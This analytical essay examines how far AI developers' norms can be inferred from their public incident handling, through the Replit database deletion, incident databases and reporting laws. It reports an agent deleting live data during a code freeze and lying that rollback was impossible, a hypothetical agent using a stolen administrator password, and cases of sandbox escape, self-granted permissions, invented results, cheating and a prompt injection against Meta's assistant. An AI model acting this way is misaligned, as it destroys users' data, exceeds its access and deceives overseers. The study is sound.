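# Limits of inferring AI developers' behavioral norms from how they handle public incidents

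## What observers try to infer, and how the inference works

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running code, editing files or sending messages. The company that builds one has to decide how it should behave when a user tells it to stop, or when a task seems to require a command that can't be undone. Many companies publish little about these decisions. Journalists, customers, regulators and researchers therefore try to infer a company's rules from how it responds to public incidents in which its agent or chatbot misbehaved.

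Observers try to infer a developer's *operative norms* from its *incident handling*. An operative norm is a rule the developer applies when it trains, releases, monitors and corrects its AI, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *stated norm* is a rule of conduct for its AI that the developer declares in public. Incident handling is everything outsiders can see the developer do after an incident: silence, statements, blame, repairs and promises. A developer builds the model or agent and a deployer puts it to use, though one company may do both.

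Observers cannot infer a developer's norm directly from its agent's conduct, because training is imprecise. An agent may break a rule that its developer seriously enforces, and another may behave well for months even though its developer has no such rule. Observers therefore look at how the company responds after an incident.

Inferring norms from incidents would matter less if developers documented their agents thoroughly. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and looked for public information on eight safety topics for each, including guardrails, sandboxing and third-party testing. They found no information for 135 of the 240 entries. Only four of the agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, a published report on a system's abilities, tests and risks.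 The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

The count is a proxy based on safety documentation. A company could fill in all eight entries without specifying what its agent should do when a user tells it to stop. The count also leaves out agents that only write code. And companies may follow practices they don't document. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese developers, for example, may comply with standards without publishing that they do.

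### The Replit incident

Replit runs a browser-based platform where users describe an application in plain language and an agent writes and runs the code, a practice called vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the agent and posting about it daily. On the ninth day he found that it had deleted his application's database. By SaaStr's account, the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, and the agent deleted it during a code freeze, an instruction to make no further changes, which Lemkin had repeated eleven times in capital letters. When he asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback would not work. This was false, as Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin then recovered the data manually.

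Lemkin's application used one database for both development, where the agent experiments, and production, where the live records are kept. The agent had direct access to it. SaaStr's team had not realized that development and production shared a database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X on July 20, calling the deletion "unacceptable" and writing that it "should never be possible". He wrote that engineers working through the weekend had begun to roll out automatic separation of development and production databases, and that a planning-only mode was coming that would let users talk to the agent without putting their code at risk. He also said that users could restore a whole project from backups with one click, according to The Stack. NDTV reports that in the same post he promised Lemkin a refund and announced a postmortem to establish exactly what had happened.

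A Replit spokesperson later told The Cyber Express that customers had previously had to configure the separation by hand, that Replit now managed it for them, and that the agent "cannot modify production data under any circumstance". The AI Incident Database preserves the article as *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025).

Outsiders can check some of this. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described the separation as a beta feature. In *Development Database*, a thread on Replit's user forum, a customer asked why a database full of live data was now labeled "Development Database". Another user answered that only the label had changed so far and that existing applications would follow. Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and, for most applications, sees it only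 through a read-only copy. Real Python also describes the planning mode, in which the agent drafts a task list before it touches code or data.

Even the basic facts are less certain than the retellings suggest. A university blog post, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, quotes an account in which Replit, not Lemkin, recovered the records. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident monitor entry with AI-generated text, lists "permanent data loss". The Stack pointed out that Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. The story that the agent ignored a freeze therefore rests on his word, his screenshots and the agent's "confession", in which it said it had "panicked". That explanation is weak evidence of how the agent works, because the agent had just given a false answer about rollback.

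### Three norms that fit one reply

Suppose that an observer accepts the main story and asks which rule Replit applies to its agent. Masad's reply fits at least three:

- The agent must obey a freeze. On this reading the disobedience was the failure, and changing one harmless line would have been a failure too. Masad's remark that Replit had heard the "code freeze" pain points this way.
- The environment must make the damage impossible. An agent will sometimes disregard instructions, so the platform has to keep it away from anything that matters. The database separation fits this rule, as does the phrase "should never be possible".
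- Replit must make the customer whole. Accidents happen, and the company owes restoration and compensation. The backups and the refund fit here.

Observers read the reply differently. Tom's Hardware, in *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, took the planned chat mode to mean that a freeze command should now "actually stick", which is the obedience norm. SaaStr concluded that the same feature would not truly enforce a freeze. SaaStr's reading is better, because a planning mode takes away the agent's ability to edit. That protects a user who switches it on, but it gives no assurance that an agent that still has its tools will obey an order to stop.

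The norms would lead to different responses if a user declared a freeze and the agent kept editing files in the development copy, with no live data in reach. Under the obedience norm, this would be a violation that Replit would want to fix. Under the environment norm, it would be a nuisance at most, because the agent stayed isolated from live data. Under the compensation norm, Replit would have nothing to refund. A customer who plans to rely on spoken instructions needs to know which norm Replit applies, and its July 20 reply does not make that clear.

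Later evidence leans towards the environment norm. The spokesperson called sandboxing, which means confining the agent so that it can do no outside harm, "the key mitigation". Two months after the incident, Replit (2025) introduced a setting for the agent's independence, whose top level, Max, offers completely autonomous planning. A company that trusts its sandbox can give an agent more freedom inside it. But a company with the obedience norm could sell the same setting if it expected the agent to stop when told, so the evidence is only mild.

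The inference can also be confounded, because something other than the operative norm could have produced the same incident handling. The Stack reported that Replit's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Replit could rewrite its instructions to those models and change what they could access, but it could not retrain them at will. A company in that position will turn to technical restrictions whether or not it cares about obedience. This problem is widespread, since Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models.

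### The chain from incident to norm

Between the deleted database and a conclusion about Replit's rules lie several steps.

1. Incident. The agent deletes the records.
2. Visibility. Lemkin posts about it. Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, put the post at almost 2.5 million views. A customer who had complained only to Replit's support desk would have left observers nothing to interpret.
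3. Statement. Masad condemns the deletion and apologizes.
4. Assigned cause. He describes an agent in development that reached a production database, which makes access the problem. He could have named the underlying model, the agent's disregard of instructions, or the customer.
5. Repair. Replit separates the databases. A repair can remove a cause or merely stop the visible symptom, and from outside the two may look alike.
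6. Claimed internal change. Replit promises a postmortem so that it can respond better in future. Outsiders see the promise, and see the changed practice only if the company shows it to them.
7. Conclusion. The observer names an operative norm.

An error at one step affects the later ones. Someone who relied on the OECD entry and believed the data was permanently lost would think Masad's statement about one-click restoration was false, and would judge the repairs and promises with that in mind.

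### How much one piece of evidence should move belief

Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the strength of each step a number. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the developer holds the norm divided by the probability that it does not. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the developer holds the norm, divided by how probable it is if the developer does not. In symbols, with N for the norm and E for the evidence:

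P(N | E) / P(not N | E) = [P(N) / P(not N)] × [P(E | N) / P(E | not N)]

A public condemnation, such as calling an incident "unacceptable", is weak evidence that a developer has the norm. Suppose 95% of developers with the norm would condemn the incident, and 85% of those without it would too, because condemning is easy and silence looks bad. These percentages are invented for illustration; nobody has measured the real ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12. An observer who began at even odds would end at 1.12 to 1, which is a probability of 1.12 / 2.12, or about 53%, an increase of three percentage points. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when it is equally easy to make whether it is true or false.

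Other evidence might turn up in 60% of cases where the developer holds the norm and in 10% of cases where it does not. The ratio is then 6, and the same observer moves from 50% to 6/7, or 86%. Among developers with the norm, this evidence is less common than a condemnation (60% against 95%), but it is far more informative because it rarely turns up without the norm.

The conclusion also depends on how common the observer thought the norm was beforehand. An observer who thinks that only one developer in five holds the norm has odds of 1 to 4. The condemnation raises that 20% to about 22%. The stronger evidence, with a ratio of 6, raises it to 60%, which still leaves a 40% chance that the developer doesn't hold the norm.

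The method is the same with several rival norms. An observer multiplies the starting probability of each norm by the probability of the evidence under it, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the three readings of Masad's reply start at a third each, and that 90% of developers with the environment norm would ship an automatic database separation within days, compared with 50% of those with the obedience norm and 30% of those with the compensation norm. The separation then raises the environment norm to 53% and lowers obedience to 29% and compensation to 18%. But those figures ignore the borrowed models. If 80% of developers with the obedience norm would ship the same separation when they cannot retrain their model, the split becomes 45%, 40% and 15%, and the repair barely distinguishes the environment norm from the obedience norm. Most of the effort in the inference goes into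 estimating what a developer with a different norm would have done in the same situation.

### Why the inference is worth attempting, and how it fails in both directions

An incident forces a developer to choose between goals, such as obedience, safety and speed, that it can promise all at once on a policy page. The developer has to decide what engineers fix first when they have only a weekend, who takes the blame, and which way to set a default.

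Replit made separate databases the default for everybody, which meant moving existing applications as well as new ones. It could have changed nothing and pointed out that customers had always been able to set up separate databases themselves, and that its quick-start guide already described the rollback function Lemkin believed did not exist. The Stack suggested that he had failed to read the manual. The change reveals more about Replit's priorities than the wording of its apology does, since a company that considered such losses the customer's responsibility would have had little reason to make it.

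However, Digital Watch reported that Replit described the separation as essential for building trust, and a company that wants businesses to put live products on its platform has a commercial motive to protect their data, whatever it thinks about agents following orders. The separation is good evidence that Replit now wants production data out of its agent's reach, but weak evidence that it wants an agent that stops when told to.

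Observers can also give a developer too little credit. A developer may hold a strict norm, have found the fault within hours, and still publish two bland sentences because its lawyers fear that a customer will quote any admission in court. In the example above, 5% of developers with the norm and 15% of those without it fail to condemn the incident. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of one third and lowers a 50% prior to 25%, a far larger shift than the condemnation produced in the other direction. Suppose instead that legal advice keeps 20% of developers with the norm quiet, and 25% of those without it. The ratio rises to 0.8, and the same silence lowers belief only to 44%. Observers who ignore the effect of legal advice will therefore judge some careful companies too harshly for saying little.

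## Which incidents the public gets to see

Most people whose agent misbehaves don't have Jason Lemkin's audience, and outsiders never learn how the developer handled their complaints. Norms inferred from public incidents are therefore based on a nonrandom sample, and a developer may behave quite differently in cases the public doesn't see.

### Six filters between an incident and the record

Observers who want more than one case usually turn to the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit articles and other documents, or to the OECD's monitor, which gathers news articles automatically. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the way into such a database as a funnel with six filters:

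1. Detection. The harm occurs in a form that somebody can notice.
2. Attribution. Somebody recognizes it as an AI failure.
3. Recording. Somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture. The database picks up the report.
6. Scope. The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Losses compound across the six filters. If each filter lets through 80% of the incidents that reach it, 26% end up in the database, and if each lets through 50%, fewer than 2% do. These rates are invented, but they show how moderate differences at each filter can make one kind of incident about seventeen times as likely as another to reach the database.

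Some failures are less visible than the Replit deletion. For example, an office worker might ask an agent to summarize staff costs. The agent has no access to the payroll folder, so it finds an administrator's saved password and uses that. The summary is correct and nothing breaks.

| Filter | The deleted database | The payroll folder |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Lemkin saw that the records were gone | Somebody would have to read the access log |
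| Attribution | The agent admitted it when he asked | The log shows the administrator's account |
| Recording | Screenshots, posted as he went along | A log entry that the company may soon delete |
| Disclosure | Lemkin had readers and a grievance | The company gains nothing by telling anyone |
| Capture | News outlets wrote about it, and both databases have an entry | There is no article to submit |
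| Scope | Lost data is plainly a harm | Probably a near miss at most |

An observer would learn more from the payroll case about whether a developer enforces limits on access. With no damage to repair and no angry customer, the developer would have little reason to act unless it objected to the breach itself.

Incidents are harder to detect with agents than with chatbots, because users read a chatbot's answers but few read every command an agent runs on the way to a result.

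To learn about a developer's norms from an incident, an observer also needs to know whose AI was involved. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack involved roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehavior to realize that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. These details come from The Decoder's article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI agents). A small firm that finds a few odd entries in its logs has much less chance of tracing them to a developer. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on misaligned agents, lists one case, a coercive blog post, in which the operator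 is still unknown and the evidence is the victim's account, so observers can't infer any particular developer's norms from it.

A user who notices a failure and knows who the developer is may still have no way to report it. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries with those for AI. They found that some model developers offer users no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms don't always capture what went wrong.

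Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions the AI Incident Database had received. Most of these contributors submit articles they come across rather than searching for incidents, so the database reflects first what interests journalists and then what interests contributors. McGregor (2020), who introduced the database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, noted that the incidents with the most reports are typically more damaging, more sensational, or both. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so an incident that newspapers keep returning to can enter it several times.

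Mengesha and colleagues also list the traits of incidents that tend to become public. These incidents are acute, dramatic, new and unmistakably the work of AI. They harm individual consumers who speak English, have resources and complain loudly, and they happen in regulated sectors or fashionable fields. Lemkin's case has nearly all of these traits. The incidents that tend to stay hidden are slow, subtle or diffuse, and hard to attribute. They affect marginalized or remote people, in unregulated fields where those who know about the harm have reasons to keep quiet. The researchers' example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes residents of certain postcodes. The operator eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Bias cases that emerge through lawsuits or academic surveys fall in between.

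The list is the researchers' judgment, not a measurement, but their search for one kind of chatbot failure gives a sense of the scale. They looked for conversations with users in the United States in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general trend stories. By extending OpenAI's published figures to other companies' chatbots, they estimated that about 4 million such conversations took place that year. The comparison is uneven because newspapers cover deaths and injuries, while the estimate is of conversations. The estimate is also rough, but even if it is a hundred times too high, the monitor held fewer than one case in ten thousand.

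### Checking a database against a mandatory record

No full list of agent incidents exists to compare the databases with. Self-driving cars are a rare kind of AI for which such a comparison is possible. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report any collision within ten days and its cars' mileage each year, and penalizes companies that don't comply. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these reports as an approximation of the truth and checked whether the AI Incident Database would have led to the same conclusions.

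The researchers borrowed the idea of phases from epidemiology. They used a fixed rule to assign each month from January 2019 to February 2025 to one of six phases, such as "no evidenced occurrence", "rapid expansion" or "endemic unmitigated", based on the number of incidents and whether it was rising. They applied the rule separately to the database's self-driving incidents and to the state's collision reports, and the two results agreed in 15.3% of months.

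Some agreement will come about by luck, and Cohen's kappa is a standard statistic that corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The expected agreement depends on how often each source uses each phase, and here it was 9.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. The phase that the database suggested for a month was almost no help in predicting the phase in the state's record.

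Much of the disagreement comes from the 46 months, out of the 85 the researchers counted, in which the database held no self-driving incidents. These months could not match because the state's record never received the "no evidenced occurrence" label. In the other 39 months, the phases agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. This agreement is somewhat better than the headline figure suggests, but still poor.

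Other comparisons in the study support the same conclusion. The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together. A statistical search for sudden shifts found five in the state's record and three in the database, and only two coincided. A shift in the state's record in August 2023, around the time the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations, did not appear in the database.

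The paper's dates span 74 months, not 85, and it gives the state's monthly total as "0–22" collisions in one passage and as at least one in another. A simple misalignment of the two series probably doesn't explain the result, though, because shifting one against the other by up to six months raised the correlation only to 0.20. The two sources also count different incidents. California's reports include minor collisions that no newspaper would cover, and the database's series seems to have included some crashes outside California and some crashes of Teslas under human supervision.

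So the kappa figure shows that the number of database entries over time is a bad guide to how often cars collide, though it doesn't show that the entries themselves are wrong. There is little reason to expect incident counts for software agents to be a better guide, because usually nobody sees an agent open the wrong folder, whereas a crash on a public street has witnesses.

Individual entries can still be useful. Abraham and colleagues report that an expert reading of the database found turning points that the statistical analysis missed. By following the reports on particular companies, they could date Waymo's first incident in California, Cruise's expansion there in 2022, and its exit after a crash in October 2023. This test is weaker than the statistical one because the researchers did the reading themselves and had also analyzed the state's data. But it suggests that reading a few well-documented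 cases closely will reveal more about a developer's norms than counting entries.

### Incidents that only insiders and testers see

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows some of what never reaches either database. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how their staff used and monitored agents. METR examined whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against attempts to shut it down.

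METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 incidents, gathered for the report, in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own tests of models that companies shared with it. Another 24 came from public documents, and METR believes that most of these happened in real use. Companies passed on the remaining two privately and anonymously. According to The Decoder, the incidents include escapes from sandboxes, agents that gave themselves wider permissions, and invented results. Many of them resemble the payroll case more than the deleted database.

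The 24 "public" incidents were hardly prominent. METR had a language-model agent search company documents to find them. Twenty-one were in Anthropic's system cards, three were in an OpenAI blog post, and none were in documents from Google or Meta. A developer could have a high count because its agents misbehave often or because its system cards are detailed, so ranking developers by these counts would penalize Anthropic for publishing.

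METR's own collection is selective too. Its testers found more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated, and the 18 incidents from its tests are the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. METR also let the companies leave the exercise without public notice and redact non-public information about themselves. The published report mentions redactions only where METR judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR dropped some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment, and acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected such decisions. But the agreements gave the companies no right to approve the report, which METR describes as an improvement on earlier arrangements.

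METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could catch all 44 incidents if companies applied it. This is only partly reassuring, because if an agent had erased its traces in ordinary use, nobody would have had an incident to write up, and the collection might look much the same. METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report. *Deviant Machines* quotes a similar warning that OpenAI attached to its own reports on misalignment, saying they "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs".

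The 44 incidents in the collection show that some misbehavior goes unpublicized, and roughly what kinds. Nobody knows how many agent sessions the incidents came from, so they don't show how much of it there is.

### How the visible cases distort the picture of handling

Incidents that stay private matter to an observer of norms partly because developers probably handle them differently from the public ones. Sensational incidents are more likely to become public and, because more is at stake, more likely to get a strict response.

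Suppose a developer has 1,000 incidents, and "strict" handling means it investigates, fixes the cause and tells the people affected. The figures in this example are invented. Of the 100 sensational incidents, the developer handles 90% strictly, and 50% become public. Of the 900 dull ones, it handles 20% strictly, and 1% become public.

| | Incidents | Strict handling | Public | Public, with strict handling |
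|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational | 100 | 90 | 50 | 45 |
| Dull | 900 | 180 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 270 | 59 | 46.8 |

The public sees 59 incidents, of which the developer handled 46.8, or 79%, strictly. Across all 1,000 incidents, the developer handled 270, or 27%, strictly. The public share is higher because 85% of the public cases are sensational, compared with 10% of all cases, even though every public case may be accurate. This is *selection bias*, an error that arises when the cases one sees differ systematically from those one doesn't.

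An observer who knew how likely each kind of incident was to become public could correct for this. Each public sensational incident would count as two, because half of such incidents become public, and each public dull incident would count as 100. The corrected estimate is (45 × 2 + 1.8 × 100) / 1,000, which is 27%. In practice the correction is unreliable, because nobody knows the real rates and the estimate depends heavily on nine dull cases. The estimate would be 19% if the developer handled one of those nine strictly and 39% if it handled three strictly.

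Publicity can also change how a company handles an incident. Masad announced repairs within days of a complaint that millions of people could see. We don't know whether Replit would have moved as fast for a customer who had only written to its support desk, but most companies work harder when reporters are asking about a problem.

This second effect makes the correction fail. If publicity raises strict handling of dull incidents from 20% to 60%, and the other numbers above stay the same, the developer handles 5.4 of the nine public dull incidents strictly and still handles 20% of the 891 hidden ones that way. The true share of strict handling rises only slightly, to 27.4%. But the observer counts each public dull incident as 100 incidents, and arrives at (45 × 2 + 5.4 × 100) / 1,000, or 63%. The public dull incidents no longer represent the hidden ones, because publicity changed how the developer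 handled them.

The same effect weakens the evidence from a single case. When the public is watching, a developer that doesn't hold a norm has almost as much reason to respond strictly to a breach as one that does, so a strict response may be no better evidence than a public condemnation. Few developers without the norm would respond strictly if nobody were watching. The incidents that would provide the best evidence of a developer's norms are therefore the ones outsiders are least likely to see.

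### Whether reporting laws would help

An obvious remedy is to require developers to report incidents, but how much this would help depends on the reporting threshold. If a law made all 100 sensational incidents in the example public but did not change the visibility of dull ones, the public would see 109 incidents, 84% of them handled strictly. That is further from the true 27% than the 79% the public sees without the law. If the law instead raised the visibility of dull incidents from 1% to 20%, the public would see 230 incidents, 35% of them handled strictly, which is fairly close to the true share.

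Existing laws set high thresholds for reporting. According to Mengesha and colleagues, writing in May 2026, the European Union's AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report them to the EU's AI Office. The reports can trigger investigations, but no authority has a mandate to combine them or share them with the public, and the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious. The Act's duties also take effect in stages, and Wei and Heim in late 2025 described the duty for high-risk systems as not yet implemented.

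California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, those trained with the most computing power, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the duty covers only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that materializes, where "catastrophic" means 50 or more deaths, more than a billion dollars of theft or damage, or chemical or biological weapons. Mengesha and colleagues read the law a little more broadly and include security breaches and loss-of-control events. But in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked for recommendations on bringing in loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack", in the words of Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances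 AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). His request suggests that the law doesn't clearly cover them.

The public will see very little of the incident reports California receives. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish annual reports that anonymize and aggregate the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). These may show how many critical incidents occurred, but they won't show which developer had them or what it did next, so they can't support any inference about a particular developer's norms.

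New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its thresholds, which match California's. A frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a "large" one also has annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. Large developers have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. They can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By late November 2026, the state had opened its registration portal and its attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the rules.

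According to the governor's press release (*Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, EIN Presswire), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so the week OpenAI took to recognize its own agents at Hugging Face would not have counted toward them. A new state office will issue annual reports, but Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement in either New York or California to make the incident reports themselves public.

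Neither state's law would have changed what the public knew about Replit. Deleting some business records is far below the threshold. The duties also apply only to companies that train frontier models, and Replit built its agent on Anthropic's models.

Reporting requirements in other places add little. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that an Illinois law with similar requirements, plus independent audits, also starts in 2027. Wei and Heim count China and South Korea among the jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, although Mengesha and colleagues found none outside the EU, California and New York. The United States has no such federal mandate.

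California may lower its threshold. On November 18, 2026, Newsom released recommendations that include wider incident reporting and independent safety testing (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026; Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). The legislature would have to turn them into law. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) goes further. It recommends that developers' reports on their internal use of AI list any concerning autonomous behavior, such as attempts at unauthorized actions, even when nothing catastrophic followed. It also recommends that the threshold be "deliberately low". The payroll case would qualify if it happened inside a developer's own offices.

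A low threshold depends on people volunteering failures that nobody else noticed. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both teach an industry about its failures and hold companies to account, because people who fear a fine tend not to report. American aviation deals with this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run a voluntary system that guarantees anonymity and offers some protection from liability. A similar system for AI agents could collect many mundane incidents, which would teach engineers how agents fail. But with the names removed, the reports wouldn't help outsiders judge how any one developer responds.

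## What developers say under reputational and legal pressure

When an incident becomes public, the developer's statement is usually the first evidence outsiders get about its norms. It is also some of the weakest evidence, because a developer without those norms has good reasons to say the same thing.

### How a threat to reputation shapes the reply

Communication scholars were studying corporate apologies long before chatbots existed. William Benoit's theory of image repair, set out in *Accounts, Excuses, and Apologies* (1995), sorts what accused people and companies say into five strategies:

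- Denial. It didn't happen, or somebody else did it.
- Evading responsibility. It was an accident, the company lacked information or control, it meant well, or somebody provoked it.
- Reducing offensiveness. The damage was small, the company does a lot of good, the critics are wrong, or the victims will get compensation.
- Corrective action. The company will repair the damage or prevent a repeat.
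- Mortification. The company admits fault and asks for forgiveness.

Masad's reply to Lemkin used the last three: a refund, a separation of the databases, and an apology.

In *Protecting Organization Reputations During a Crisis* (2007), W. Timothy Coombs summarizes his situational crisis communication theory, which recommends a response for each kind of crisis. The threat to a company's reputation depends mainly on how responsible the public holds it for the crisis. People assign little responsibility when the company is itself a victim, as in sabotage, more when its equipment fails unexpectedly, and most when it knowingly took a risk or broke a rule. A history of similar crises or a bad reputation increases the threat. Coombs advises companies to tell victims first how to protect themselves. They can then deny a false rumor, offer excuses for a one-off accident, and apologize or compensate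 victims when the public holds the company responsible.

This is advice to managers, and companies don't always follow it, sometimes because their lawyers object. When communications staff do follow it, the form of the reply depends on how the public sees the incident, not on the company's rules for its AI. Someone who knew only that millions of people had seen Lemkin's post and that Replit's setup had let the agent reach live data could have predicted an apology and an offer of compensation.

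### Why different developers issue the same apology

Game theorists call it *pooling* when senders who differ in some hidden respect all choose the same message. Suppose any developer that apologizes loses 2 units through embarrassment and legal risk, while any developer that stays silent loses 10 units through lost trust. Developers will then apologize whether or not they hold the norm, so the apology has a likelihood ratio of 1. An observer who thought there was a 30% chance that the developer held the norm should still think so afterwards. Nor is an eloquent apology better evidence of the norm if every developer can hire the same writers.

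The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. If a developer tells a government agency which of its servers has a security hole, it gains nothing by naming the wrong one, so the agency can probably believe it. The agency has less reason to believe the developer's assurance that it takes safety seriously, because the developer would want to be believed whether or not that was true.

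### What companies say and do after incidents

Since 2023, the editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged reports that contain an official response from the organization responsible. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. It found the tag on 163 reports across 48 incidents, but 97% of those reports did not meet the database's own definition of a response. The editors had also tagged protests by victims, proposals by lawmakers, and companies' replies to journalists' questions.

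The paper gives two counts of the genuine responses, "5 out of the 64" in one place and 5 of 163 in another. Only the second matches the 97% figure, since 5 of 163 is 3% and 5 of 64 is 8%. The five include Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release, and Google's statement about inaccurate historical images from its Gemini chatbot. In these responses the companies said they intended to learn and improve, but Richards and colleagues found no mention of what they had learned or would do differently.

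The count of five certainly understates how often developers respond, because the database includes a response only if a volunteer submits it. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) used another collection, the AIAAIC repository, and found public statements by those responsible in 541 of 1,060 cases (51%), including denials, justifications and answers to reporters. The comparison is loose because the collections differ, but it suggests that companies often answer when asked and seldom volunteer an account.

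Xiao and colleagues also recorded what else happened after each incident, and who did it.

| Action | Cases in which anyone took it | Cases in which an AI company took it |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51% | 46% |
| Investigation | 34% | 7% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11% | 9% |
| Change to the AI's design or development | 11% | 10% |
| Change to a law or policy | 7% | 3% |
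| Compensation | 6% | 5% |
| Permanent end of a product or feature | 4% | 4% |

The researchers grouped these actions, together with public outcry, lawsuits and penalties, under four goals. They found acknowledgment of the harm in 54% of cases, attribution of responsibility in 47%, remedy in 15% and reform in 28%. Attribution rarely means that a company accepted responsibility, because regulators carried out most of the investigations. The reform figure includes laws passed by governments and the removal of individual pieces of content, which can leave the underlying flaw in place.

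AI companies were more than four times as likely to make a statement as to change the design. The real gap may be somewhat smaller, since a company can change a system without telling anyone. A language model did most of the coding and agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions in a test sample, so the small percentages are rough.

How a developer responds to an incident may depend on who was harmed. Richards and colleagues point out that Microsoft responded with a blog post when the Tay incident harmed users, but opened an official inquiry within a month when its AI harmed another organization. They offer this single pair of cases as tentative evidence. If the pattern holds, an observer who saw only the second case would overestimate how strictly Microsoft responds when users are harmed.

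Companies have more reason to be careful in their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where they can be liable for misleading investors. They must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, including risks from AI. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that the companies involved made before and after each one. In half of the cases, the company did not mention that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. In most of the others, it had already warned of the risk. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%), and in another 23 cases they revised an existing warning to refer to the incident's technology, product or harm.

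Companies' warnings about AI risks had little connection to their own incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues identified 972 cases of a company beginning to disclose a type of AI risk. Only 6% came within a year after an incident of the same type at that company. Of all 972, 94% came in 2023 or later, once ChatGPT had made AI a standard subject for annual reports. Companies with very different records adopted similar warnings at about the same time, which is close to what signaling theory calls pooling.

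In January 2026, Meta warned investors about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents." In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI reads. In April, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to reset passwords and took over Instagram accounts. Meta reworded the warning in its next filing but added nothing about this kind of failure.

An observer can't conclude from such an omission that Meta has no rule against what its assistant did, because a company of its size may reasonably judge that a few stolen accounts don't matter to investors. The study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

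### The Medicare portal and what the dates add

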